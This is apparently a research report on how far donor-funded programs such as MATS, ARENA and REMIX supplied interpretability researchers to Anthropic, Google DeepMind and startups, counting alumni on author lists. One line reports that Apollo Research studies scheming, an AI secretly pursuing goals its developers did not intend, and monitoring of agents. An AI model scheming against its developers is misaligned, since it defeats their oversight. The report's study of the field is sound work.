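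| Program | First cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Late 2021 | 10–12 weeks, with a possible extension | $19,200 in total (January 2027) | $24,000 in total | MATS |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | March 2025 | 4 months (6 in the pilot) | $3,850 a week (May and July 2026) | About $15,000 a month | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 | Nearly 5 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | OpenAI; Particle.news |

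At these rates, an Anthropic fellow costs roughly $127,000 in stipend and computing, about three times as much as a MATS fellow. A hundred Anthropic fellows would cost nearly $13 million, compared with the roughly $20 million that MATS received from its main funders in 2025. Whatever the labs would have done in 2022, at least one now pays for training on a scale comparable to the donors'.

Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full-time on AI safety. It had earlier said, in a job posting for the 2026 cohorts, that over 40% received a full-time offer. Some fellows may have declined offers, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that hiring slowed. If Anthropic hired 35% of 200 fellows, that would be about 70 people. Anthropic does not say how many joined the interpretability team, and its fellows also work on security, model welfare and several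 other subjects. But if only a tenth of the 70 did, that would be seven people in under two years, as many as Nanda counted in August 2025 among his former fellows at all the frontier labs. The 35% is not comparable with Nanda's 14%, because Anthropic counts every kind of safety job and makes the offers itself.

### Did the labs copy the donors?

Supporters of the rival view can cite the Anthropic program as proof that labs will pay for this kind of training. Donors can answer that the labs did so only after MATS had shown that it worked. The two programs are alike in that they match newcomers with working researchers for a few months and direct them towards a public result, without making them employees of the mentor's company. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship has the same features, and its reported pay is identical to Anthropic's, so one lab may have copied the other.

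Anthropic said it launched the program because its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, which led it to conclude that supporting newcomers could speed up its safety work. This is the best evidence on the question, but it could support either side because Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether those collaborators came through MATS. If many of them were MATS fellows, donors had paid for the work that persuaded Anthropic. If Anthropic's researchers had found them independently, the company could have reached the same conclusion without MATS.

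Anthropic's first cohort began more than three years after MATS's, which suggests that Anthropic copied the program. But Anthropic was a much smaller company in 2022, with fewer mentors and less money, and it might have waited until 2025 anyway. The grants could even have delayed Anthropic's fellowship, because the company had less reason to set up its own while donors were paying for fellows whom its staff could mentor and later recruit.

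OpenAI may also have had a reason unrelated to training for announcing its fellowship when it did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, it made the announcement hours after *The New Yorker* reported that it had dissolved two of its safety teams. The *New Yorker* article can hardly have prompted the program itself, since a company can't arrange mentors, workspace and an application process in a few hours.

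The labs still rely on an outside organization to run these fellowships. Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit that supports AI safety research, manages applications and interviews for Anthropic and runs the fellows' Berkeley workspace. It also provides space for OpenAI's fellows. This supports the defenders' claim that mentors need someone else to handle the practical side, but that organization doesn't have to depend on grants, because a lab can pay a nonprofit for its services.

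If the labs did copy MATS, its donors deserve credit for more than the people it trained, because they also paid to develop a training method that companies now use themselves. But another grant would then add less than the early ones did, at least for applicants whom Anthropic would accept and pay.

### Where the two views part

The disagreement comes down to three questions:

1. **How many members of the lab teams are alumni?** The answer depends on whether Engels and Gurnee count as products of MATS, of their universities or of both. It also depends on the date, because people change teams. Bricken, for example, now works in Anthropic's Alignment Science group.
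2. **What did the programs teach them?** A software engineer who first studied a model's internals at ARENA or REMIX gained something different from a doctoral student who arrived at MATS with several papers. Where there was real teaching, it also matters whether the program's staff did it or a mentor from a lab.
3. **What would have happened to them otherwise?** A fellow might have joined the same team at the same time, joined it a year or two later, or never gone into interpretability. Asking them is only a partial solution. As Patel remarked to Bricken and Douglas on the Dwarkesh Podcast, people tend to put their own careers down to chance but assume that other people's would have turned out much the same anyway.

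## How many Anthropic and Google DeepMind researchers are program alumni

A major Anthropic interpretability paper from July 2026 has 16 authors, at least four of whom had been MATS fellows. A strategy statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, dated December 2025, has eight authors, at least three of whom had been MATS fellows. These figures come from author lists because neither company seems to publish a list of its interpretability staff.

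Counting the alumni in an author list requires finding out how each author got into the field. This is fairly easy for MATS, which identifies the fellows among the authors on its pages about their papers. Courses such as MLAB and ARENA usually leave no such record, so any count made this way consists mostly of MATS alumni.

In the tables below, an author counts as an alumnus only if a public record shows that they took part in a program, and as having come by another route only if there is a public account of that route. The rest could be either, so the number of alumni is a minimum and the true number is probably higher.

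The share of alumni among a paper's authors depends heavily on which paper is chosen. ML Anthology, a database of machine learning research, lists 46 publications by Neel Nanda, who wrote many of them with people he was supervising. One that appeared at a 2026 conference was written by Nanda, his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan, and two people MATS names as its fellows, Anna Soligo and Edward Turner. Half of that paper's authors are alumni, but this doesn't show who works at Google DeepMind.

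Some Anthropic papers have the same problem. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reported that a single neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The result is important, but the paper has only two authors, and Jasmine Shone worked on it in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Papers with many authors from the same team are a better guide to how many of its researchers are alumni.

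### Anthropic in 2023 and 2026

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., October 2023) broke down the activity of a very small language model into features that people could understand. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first one's activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. The paper had 24 authors, all at Anthropic.

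| Route | Number | Authors of *Towards Monosemanticity* |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | 0 | None confirmed |
| Another route | 4 | Trenton Bricken, Joshua Batson, Shan Carter, Chris Olah |
| Not established | 20 | Cem Anil, Amanda Askell, Josiah Burke, Brian Chen, Tom Conerly, Carson Denison, Tom Henighan, Tristan Hume, Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Joseph, Shauna Kravec, Robert Lasenby, Tim Maxwell, Brayden McLean, Karina Nguyen, Nicholas Schiefer, Alex Tamkin, Adly Templeton, Nicholas Turner, Yifan Wu |

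Bricken's background was a doctoral program and a residency, and Batson's was mathematics and biology. Carter and Olah co-wrote Multimodal Neurons, which a bibliography at Transformer Circuits dates to 2021, before MATS had any alumni. Five sixths of the authors are in the last row, so the zero in the first row does not show that the team had no alumni.

The list also shows why a count of authors can include people who aren't interpretability staff. Large companies often credit people from other teams who built the software or gave advice. Amanda Askell, who is on the list, is best known for her work on Claude's character.

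The second paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, came out in July 2026. Its main tool estimates how strongly a model's internal activity at a given point inclines it to say each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. The researchers used it to find that models keep a small set of concepts in a form ready to be put into words, and reason with them silently. When the researchers suppressed this set, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In a slide presentation about the paper, Liang (2026) lists 16 authors and gives their affiliation as Anthropic.

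| Route | Number | Authors of the workspace paper |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 4 | Wes Gurnee, Mateusz Piotrowski, Anna Soligo, Paul Bogdan |
| Another route | 3 | Subhash Kantamneni, Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson |
| Not established | 9 | Nicholas Sofroniew, Adam Pearce, Isaac Kauvar, Runjin Chen, Euan Ong, Rowan Wang, Ben Thompson, David Abrahams, Jack Lindsey |

MATS lists all four people in the first row as fellows. Gurnee, Soligo and Bogdan each wrote a MATS paper with Nanda. Piotrowski instead worked with Riechers and colleagues, studying small transformers trained on artificial data with a known statistical structure. They found evidence that the networks update something like a set of beliefs as they process input.

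Two of the four have also taken part in Anthropic's own program. Piotrowski helped build the circuit-tracing tool that came out of it, and Soligo describes a project she did as an Anthropic fellow with William Saunders and Vlad Mikulik. Anthropic also had a chance to train and assess them, so MATS isn't solely responsible for their being there. The affiliation on the paper doesn't distinguish fellows from permanent employees, so they may have signed it as fellows. The paper has at least four alumni among its authors, but the team may have fewer on its staff.

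Fellows also appear regularly in the team's less formal publications. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a series in which the team shares early results, included a post on a Fellows Program project about a variant of the sparse autoencoder. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the central tool from the workspace paper in another *Circuits Updates* post. Kola Ayonrinde led that project as a fellow. A count of the names in these updates would therefore include trainees as well as the staff who supervise them.

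Author lists also leave people out. The workspace paper does not list Arthur Conmy, the MATS alumnus who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, or Hoagy Cunningham, another MATS alumnus, who co-wrote the team's *Circuit Tracing* paper in 2025. They may have been working on something else, or Conmy may have joined too late to contribute.

Counting all of MATS's alumni at Anthropic would exaggerate the program's contribution to the interpretability team, because some of them work in other areas. MATS's page for prospective applicants, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, features three alumni who work at Anthropic, and none of their profiles mentions the interpretability team. Johannes Treutlein works on alignment stress-testing, Dan Valentine works on methods for supervising AI systems, and Nina Panickssery has mentored projects on the alignment of language models. Panickssery comes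 closest to interpretability, because her MATS paper was about steering a model by adding to its internal activity.

### Google DeepMind in 2025

The best list of interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which eight people signed in December 2025. It explained why the mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now preferred to work directly on safety problems. Because it sets out the whole team's plans, it is more likely than a technical paper to name the team's regular members.

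| Route | Number | Authors of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 3 | Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai |
| ARENA | 1 | Callum McDougall |
| Another route | 1 | Neel Nanda |
| Not established | 3 | Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár, Lewis Smith |

At least three of the eight people (38%) came through MATS, and McDougall came through ARENA. The programs therefore supplied at least half of the list, even if the three people in the last row all came some other way. Each person accounts for 12.5 percentage points, so one departure could change the share a lot, and Conmy has already left.

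In 2025, Nanda estimated that his own team had about eight people and Anthropic's had 25 or more. Author lists from that year are similar in size. The strategy statement has eight authors, and *Circuit Tracing* has 27, according to the references in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. This is some evidence that the lists are not very different from the teams, although the people on them could still differ. Anthropic's team may also be larger now, since Anthropic said in a job posting that it was actively adding research engineers and research scientists.

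McDougall is on both 2025 lists, which suggests that he moved between the companies or worked with both. Counting him once, the lists contain 34 people, including five confirmed MATS alumni. Adding McDougall to those five makes six, or about 18%. This is close to the fifth that Nanda's count of seven former fellows would imply if all seven worked on these two teams. But the two figures cover different people. Cunningham did not write his MATS paper with Nanda, and only four people on the lists (Gurnee, Engels, Conmy and Chughtai) are both confirmed MATS alumni and known to have worked with Nanda. Some of the others Nanda counted may be among the authors whose routes are not established, or at another lab.

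Most of the alumni on Google DeepMind's list seem to have joined recently. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a January 2025 survey by researchers from across the field, lists Nanda and Conmy at Google DeepMind and Chughtai at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Chughtai therefore joined Google DeepMind later that year. McDougall probably did too, since he is named on Anthropic's paper. Of the four people on the list who came through MATS or ARENA, only Conmy is documented as working at Google DeepMind at the start of 2025.

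### Six careers

Some of these people had published good interpretability research before MATS and others had barely worked on the subject, so a count of alumni doesn't show how much their prior experience differed.

Wes Gurnee joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23, with Nanda as his mentor. His cohort spent six weeks online and then two months in Berkeley. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the resulting paper by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, examined how many neurons a language model needs to represent a given feature of a text. The researchers trained simple classifiers that could use only a limited number of neurons, and varied the limit. If a classifier does well with just one neuron, that neuron probably carries much of the information.

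Another author was Dimitris Bertsimas, with whom Gurnee also worked at MIT, so the paper came from both the program and the university. Gurnee then finished his doctorate and went to Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Circuit Tracing* about two years after his MATS cohort. By July 2026 he was first author of the workspace paper, which had 16 authors. A company considering him in 2024 or 2025 could have judged him by plenty of work besides what he did at MATS, though he did some of that work with fellows from later MATS cohorts.

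Hoagy Cunningham reached one of Anthropic's main ideas at about the same time Anthropic did. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, published by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues on September 15, 2023, showed that sparse autoencoders could find features that were easier to interpret than those from other methods. In a test on the kind of sentence about Bob and Alice that Redwood had studied, the technique also located the features responsible for the model's answer more precisely than earlier methods could. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used the same technique, came out 19 days later.

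By 2025 Cunningham's name was on an Anthropic paper. There is no public account of why Anthropic hired him, but he had independently done what its team was doing, which would have made him a strong candidate. His earlier paper on that work has more than 1,000 citations, and MATS names him as the fellow behind it. His case is better evidence for the programs than Gurnee's because that work was itself a MATS project, though he could perhaps have done it elsewhere, since the method didn't require access to a company's models.

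Arthur Conmy probably learned less from MATS, since he already had several good interpretability papers when he joined Nanda's stream. The main benefit for him may have been working closely with Nanda, his future manager. He was at Google DeepMind by January 2025, and by that August he was leading its applied interpretability team under Nanda. While there, he also helped train two fellows by co-authoring their 2025 paper. He later moved to Anthropic.

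Paul Bogdan, one of those two fellows, came from a much more distant field. He describes himself as a postdoctoral researcher in psychology and neuroscience. He says his best-known paper examined 20 years of psychology research to see which kinds of findings hold up when others repeat the study. He is presumably the neuroscientist Nanda mentioned among his 33 recent fellows. In summer 2025 he was working with Nanda on the written reasoning that models produce before they answer.

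Bogdan, Macar and colleagues tested which sentences in that reasoning affect the result. They had the model write many replacements for a sentence, kept those that meant something different, and let the model continue from each one. If its answers changed, the original sentence mattered. They called this a black-box method because it requires no access to the network's internals, so it might not count as interpretability under a strict definition.

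About a year later, Bogdan was an author of Anthropic's workspace paper, which does look inside the network. The same paper cites a separate study by Bogdan and Jack Lindsey, which found that a model stores facts about the person under discussion differently from facts about someone mentioned earlier. His move from another science to a lab team's research is the fastest on any of these lists. However, he was an experienced scientist, and Anthropic had been recruiting people from other sciences for years. The program may have taught him the subject, but he already knew how to run experiments and analyze the results.

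Bilal Chughtai took longer to join a lab team. MATS lists his work under its summer 2022 cohort of 31 fellows. With Lawrence Chan and Nanda, he trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group (a set of operations, such as rotations, that follow certain rules) and worked out the algorithm the networks had learned. Different networks used the same family of circuits, but which of those circuits a particular network learned was arbitrary. He was at Apollo Research in January 2025 and at Google DeepMind by December, more than three years after that cohort. A count of alumni on lab teams a year or two after MATS would therefore have missed him. He would be included now, although Apollo may have contributed more than MATS to his getting the job.

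Subhash Kantamneni is the most useful comparison because, as far as the public record shows, he joined Anthropic without having been a MATS fellow. In April 2025 he was a master's student at MIT under Max Tegmark and had a place in a doctoral program at Berkeley, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025). He had worked closely with Josh Engels, who was also in Tegmark's group. Kantamneni, Engels, Tegmark, Nanda and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders make it easier to detect concepts in a model's internal activity when, for instance, examples are scarce or some labels are wrong.

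MATS's page on the paper names Engels as a fellow but not Kantamneni, so only Engels counts as an alumnus. The two were students in the same research group and wrote the paper with the same senior researchers. Engels went to Google DeepMind, and Kantamneni's name appeared on an Anthropic paper in 2026. Kantamneni may have benefited from MATS indirectly, because it had connected Engels with Nanda, or MIT may have been enough to get either of them into lab research. Their careers are consistent with both explanations, but they show that a MATS fellowship wasn't a requirement.

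Across all four lists, eight people are confirmed MATS alumni. All but Cunningham and Piotrowski wrote papers with Nanda or were in his stream. Among the people whose routes are known, the program's contribution therefore came largely through one of its dozens of mentors. Nanda's fellows may be easier to trace than others because he publishes so much with them, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

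### Founders, leaders and newer staff

None of the people known to have started or led the Anthropic team is a confirmed program alumnus. In January 2024, Olah, Carter, Jermyn, Batson and Henighan signed a statement of the team's priorities in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), and in April they signed a post about open roles. Olah, Carter and Batson did not come through a training program, while Jermyn's and Henighan's routes are not established. By December 2026, Lindsey was writing the statement of priorities alone, and his route is not established either. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, learned interpretability at Anthropic and through independent work.

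Timing largely explains this, since the first fellows could only join teams that others had set up, and few would have had time to become team leaders by 2024.

The workspace paper fits this pattern. The four MATS alumni are listed first, fourth, seventh and eighth among its 16 authors, while the three people who came by other routes are 13th to 15th. Machine learning papers often list the people who did most of the daily work first and the senior researchers last. The order is only a rough sign of rank, and seniority evidently doesn't explain Kantamneni's place near the end, since he was a master's student in 2025.

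Some alumni have moved beyond junior posts. Conmy was leading a team at Google DeepMind within a few years of his fellowship, and Gurnee was a core contributor to the workspace paper. If the early fellows stay in the field, more of them should become leaders because they will have been there longer.

### Has the share grown?

| Paper | Date | Authors | Alumni | Another route | Not established | Possible alumni share |
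|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | October 2023 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0–83% |
| *Circuit Tracing* | 2025 | 27 | 3 | 5 | 19 | 11–81% |
| Workspace paper | July 2026 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25–81% |
| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* | December 2025 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 50–88% |

The first three rows are Anthropic's and the last is Google DeepMind's. The alumni include McDougall, who co-wrote both *Circuit Tracing* and the Google DeepMind statement. The lower end of each range assumes that nobody whose route is unknown attended a program, and the upper end assumes that they all did. Neither assumption is realistic, but the range between them shows how much is uncertain.

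At Anthropic, the lower figure rises from zero to 11% and then to 25%. The upper figure hardly changes, so from the lists alone, the true share could have stayed the same. A share of 25% in October 2023 would require six of the 20 people with unknown routes to be alumni. That is possible but would have been surprising at the time, because MATS's first two full-scale cohorts, in summer 2022 and winter 2022–23, had only 89 fellows, most of whom worked on something other than interpretability or went elsewhere. MATS names OpenAI and EleutherAI among the organizations that the summer cohort's mentors came from, but not Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

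By autumn 2026 MATS had trained more than 527 people, nearly six times as many as in those two cohorts. This growth could have raised alumni's share of a team considerably even if each fellow's chance of joining it had not improved. The eight confirmed alumni on these lists are about 1.5% of everyone MATS has trained.

Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved over the previous year from trying to understand networks completely to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. Such research may suit people who have spent a few months on a well-chosen safety problem, and need fewer of the engineers who built the large systems for the earlier work. Some of the apparent growth could therefore come from comparing different kinds of paper.

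It is still very likely that the share of program alumni at Anthropic has grown since 2023. Whether it has kept growing since 2025 is much less clear, because that depends on whether Piotrowski and Soligo, who also went through Anthropic's own program, are counted. Without them, the workspace paper would have two confirmed alumni among 14 authors, or 14%, hardly more than the 11% for *Circuit Tracing*.

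## Startups: founders and staff who came through the programs

Bilal Chughtai, a MATS fellow, worked at Apollo Research before joining Google DeepMind. Another MATS fellow had helped found Apollo, so MATS may have helped Chughtai both by training him and by helping to create his employer. A count of program alumni on lab teams would miss a colleague who learned interpretability at Apollo before joining a lab but never attended a program.

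People who credit the programs with interpretability startups may mean that alumni founded them or that alumni work at them. An alumnus runs Apollo. None of Goodfire's founders is a confirmed alumnus, but at least one of its researchers is.

### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, took part in MATS in winter 2022–23, with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as his mentor. He had already done a doctorate in machine learning and some independent alignment research. In a testimonial in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let many of Apollo's founders get to know one another and follow each other's research before committing to anything.

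The timing fits his account. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) introduced the organization on May 30, 2023, within months of his cohort. It listed eight starting members and reported that many of them had worked together before. It also reported that a lack of money was holding the organization back, and estimated a first-year shortfall of $1.4 million.

Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs the following month, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a later one of $2,178,700. Even if Hobbhahn is right that Apollo needed MATS, it probably needed these grants too. The same funder paid for both, so how the credit is divided matters little to the donors but a good deal to anyone judging MATS alone.

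Apollo began with the nonprofit Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It expected more demand for its work than a nonprofit could meet, and had raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research.

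Apollo Research originally split its research agenda evenly between interpretability and testing models' behavior for signs of deception. In a 2023 hiring notice, Apollo said that Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun led the interpretability work, with advice from co-founder Lee Sharkey. At least six Apollo researchers helped write the survey of open problems that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025.

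That month, Braun, Bushnaq, Sharkey and two others also published a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It breaks down a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than its activity, as a sparse autoencoder does. The researchers look for parts that add up to the original network, are individually simple, and are needed only a few at a time. To find them, they run the network on an input, estimate how much each part influenced the output, and run it again with only the most influential parts. They then adjust those parts so that the second output is closer to the first.

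The people behind this work soon began to leave. Filan (2025) introduced Sharkey that June in *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, as a Goodfire researcher who had recently left Apollo. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the parameter decomposition paper, went to the nonprofit FAR.AI, left in February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Stefan Heimersheim*.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes the organization's work on scheming (when an AI secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend), monitoring AI agents, and governance, but does not mention interpretability. Apollo therefore seems to have dropped interpretability as a separate line of research, although it may still use some of the techniques.

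Of the six Apollo researchers who co-wrote the January 2025 survey, Chughtai and Heimersheim have since moved to Google DeepMind and Sharkey to Goodfire. Heimersheim has a doctorate in astronomy and isn't a confirmed alumnus of any program. If Apollo would not have existed without MATS, and he would not have reached Google DeepMind without Apollo, then MATS helped supply a lab researcher who would not appear in a count of its alumni. Both conditions are uncertain, especially the second, because a capable astronomer could have learned interpretability elsewhere.

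### Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs

Jesse Hoogland, executive director of Timaeus, was in the same MATS cohort as Hobbhahn, and Hubinger mentored both. Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training while in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI. On the lab teams, by contrast, most of the confirmed MATS alumni had worked with Neel Nanda.

He then helped organize two conferences, which led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. It draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models like neural networks learn. According to MATS, Timaeus still works on both.

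Hoogland calls MATS the inflection point that set him up to become a technical AI safety researcher. The best evidence about its effect on Timaeus itself is a more cautious response to MATS's 2024 alumni survey from a Timaeus founder, whom MATS did not name. The founder described the program's influence as very hard to judge, and thought that something like the agenda would probably have existed anyway, "but we probably accelerated it by more than a year".

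In this answer, "we" most naturally means the founders of Timaeus, so the year is an estimate of how much they sped up the research, not of how much MATS sped them up. MATS would deserve credit for the whole year only if the founders could not have started Timaeus without it.

In another answer in the survey, an alumnus who had organized two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment said that probably no version of them would have happened without MATS. If these were the conferences that led to the agenda, MATS may have mattered more to Timaeus than the first answer suggests. The survey also shows that Timaeus existed by 2024, within about a year and a half of Hoogland's cohort.

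MATS lists Simplex and Leap Labs among the startups its alumni co-founded, but the list doesn't include the founders' names or any account of how MATS helped them. Leap was involved in interpretability in January 2025, when its Jessica Rumbelow co-authored the survey by Sharkey and colleagues. Decode Research builds interpretability tools. According to MATS's *Michael Pearce*, a fellow from the summer 2024 cohort co-founded it.

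Joseph Bloom, a former fellow in Nanda's stream, was also at Decode in early 2025. He now leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. Like Chughtai, he worked at a small organization between MATS and a larger employer, but the institute is a government body, so a count of lab hires would not include him.

### Who is in the 10%

When it advertised its summer 2026 program, MATS said that around 10% of its alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. In an earlier advertisement, it counted only alumni who had finished before 2025 and only startups that were still active. The 10% may therefore not apply to all 446 people MATS had trained by the time of the later advertisement, which would mean about 45 founders.

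That advertisement appeared in 2025, when MATS had trained about 450 people. Its most recent program had 98 participants, none of whom could have finished before 2025. The 10% therefore applied to at most about 350 people, which means at most about 35 founders.

There were probably fewer startups than founders, because two alumni who start an organization together count as two founders. Hobbhahn's remark that MATS introduced many of Apollo's founders to one another suggests that Apollo alone may account for several founders. "Startup" is also a loose term here, since MATS was already counting Apollo before Apollo became a company.

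Few of the founders seem to work on interpretability. The two advertisements list seven organizations: Apollo, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Atla AI, Theorem and Workshop Labs. The first four have done interpretability research, though Apollo has apparently stopped. If Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs each had two alumni founders, that would be six people, or less than 2% of the alumni MATS was counting. The true number could be higher, since MATS said its lists were incomplete, and neither included Decode.

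The 10% also doesn't show how many of these people became founders because of MATS, though some alumni credit the program heavily. In the 2024 survey, a founder of Cadenza Labs, an alignment organization, said it probably wouldn't have existed in any form without MATS. Kay Kozaronek, who now works on AI diplomacy, says MATS gave him an entrepreneurial spirit and taught him about fundraising.

Some fellows may have already had the ability and ambition to found an organization when they arrived. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS reported that mentors thought 16% of the 56 fellows they assessed, about nine people, could found a new AI safety research organization. The mentors assessed what fellows could do by the end of the program and did not say how many could have done it at the start.

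MATS now has a track for people who are launching new AI safety organizations. Anyone admitted because they already plan to start one will raise the share of founders among the alumni, whether or not the program changes their plans. This will make it harder to tell how many alumni became founders because of the program.

### Goodfire's founders and money

Goodfire's founders came from a recruiting startup and Google DeepMind. Eric Ho, the chief executive, and Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, had worked together at RippleMatch, which used AI to match job seekers with employers. Both left in 2023 because they had come to think reducing AI risks was more important, according to Contrary Research, a site run by an investment firm. That December, Ho argued on the forum LessWrong that AI safety companies could grow much faster than nonprofits.

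Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. He had written a document expressing many of the same beliefs that Ho and Balsam held. He left Google in March 2024 and started Goodfire with them in June. Ho and Balsam shared some ideas and online meeting places with the people who ran the grant-funded programs, but that is a much weaker connection than having attended one.

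Goodfire raised its money from investors, starting with a $7 million round. It then raised $50 million (*Announcing Our $50M Series A*) and in early 2026 announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The three rounds total $207 million, about 56 times what Open Philanthropy gave Apollo in the two grants above. In a job posting, Goodfire describes itself as a public benefit corporation and lists Anthropic, which has its own interpretability team, among its investors.

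Donors did not need to create Goodfire, then, but they may have helped train the people it hired.

### Who works at Goodfire

| Person | Role at Goodfire | Earlier work | Known connection to MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Ho | Chief executive and co-founder | RippleMatch | None |
| Dan Balsam | Chief technology officer and co-founder | RippleMatch | None |
| Tom McGrath | Chief scientist and co-founder | Google DeepMind | None |
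| Lee Sharkey | Principal investigator | Conjecture, Apollo Research | Mentor |
| Nick Cammarata | Researcher | OpenAI | None |
| Michael Pearce | Researcher | Doctorate in physics at Stanford | Fellow |
| Myra Deng | Head of product | Two Sigma, an investment firm | None |
| Mark Bissell | Member of technical staff | Palantir, a software company | None |

Pearce is the only confirmed fellow in the table. Three Goodfire research posts published between February and May 2025 credit seven more people, whose routes into the field are not established. One of the 15 named staff is therefore a confirmed alumnus, but this does not show that alumni are rare at Goodfire.

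In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an early 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Deng recommended MATS to people entering the field and said that "a lot of our full-time staff" had gone through it. Goodfire had just over 40 employees at the time. Deng gave no number, so "a lot" could mean six people or 20. But she was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to exaggerate another organization's importance. MATS also lists Goodfire among the employers that have hired its alumni.

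Goodfire describes its own staff differently. It mentions founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from large technology companies, but no training programs. Both descriptions can be true, because a company trying to impress customers would rather mention OpenAI than a 10-week fellowship.

Pearce, like Gurnee and Engels, came through both a university and MATS. He finished a doctorate on the physics of evolving populations and ecosystems, then spent summer 2024 at MATS working with Sharkey, who was then at Apollo. One of his projects was to break down the features found by a sparse autoencoder into simpler ones. At Goodfire, he applies interpretability to scientific models. His doctorate gave him the scientific background, and MATS gave him interpretability research experience and a mentor who now also works at Goodfire.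 It isn't on record which of these mattered most to Goodfire, or whether Pearce or Sharkey joined first.

Sharkey has trained MATS fellows but isn't a confirmed alumnus. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture before he co-founded Apollo, and his team has since developed further versions of parameter decomposition. Counting him alongside Pearce would double the number of people at Goodfire with a known connection to MATS, but it would credit the program with producing someone who taught in it. If Hobbhahn is right that Apollo depended on MATS, the program may still have helped Goodfire indirectly, because Sharkey did much of his recent research at Apollo.

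Goodfire now trains newcomers too, through a fellowship that Deng mentioned. Its job posting describes a small group of fellows who work directly with its technical staff on tools for customers. Goodfire has raised $207 million and can afford this, so it may come to depend less on donors to train its junior staff, but Deng still recommended MATS first.

Startup staff may also become lab employees through an acquisition. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If a frontier lab did buy Goodfire, Pearce and any other MATS alumni there would become lab employees, and MATS's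 placement rate at frontier labs would rise even though the program had trained no one new.

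## What REMIX and ARENA added

MATS accounts for nearly all the confirmed program alumni at the labs and at Goodfire. REMIX lasted about a month, and ARENA devotes just one week to interpretability. If these courses helped staff the lab teams, they must have taught people a lot very quickly or helped them reach the next step.

### The plan for REMIX

Researchers at Redwood Research had worked out roughly how GPT-2-small completes a sentence about Bob and Alice. They wanted many more explanations like this, partly to learn whether different models perform the same task in the same way. Redwood also hoped to hire some REMIX participants and to practice running a large collaborative project, in case alignment research ever needed one.

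A large group of newcomers would previously have been hard to use because there was no clear standard for telling good explanations from bad ones. Redwood thought it had partly solved this problem with a method called causal scrubbing. Participants could explore with any technique, but they had to apply causal scrubbing to all the serious work they submitted for internal review.

An explanation of how a network does something implies that much of the network's internal activity doesn't affect that behavior. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace the activity that should make no difference with activity from a run on another input, then check whether the behavior changes. If it does, the explanation has missed something, but the explanation could still be wrong even if the behavior stays the same.

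Suppose someone thinks that when GPT-2-small processes text about a war that began in 1732, a certain attention head passes on only the number 32. Replacing the head's output with its output for a pilgrimage that began in 1532 should then not make the model's predictions worse. If it does, the head was passing on something else as well.

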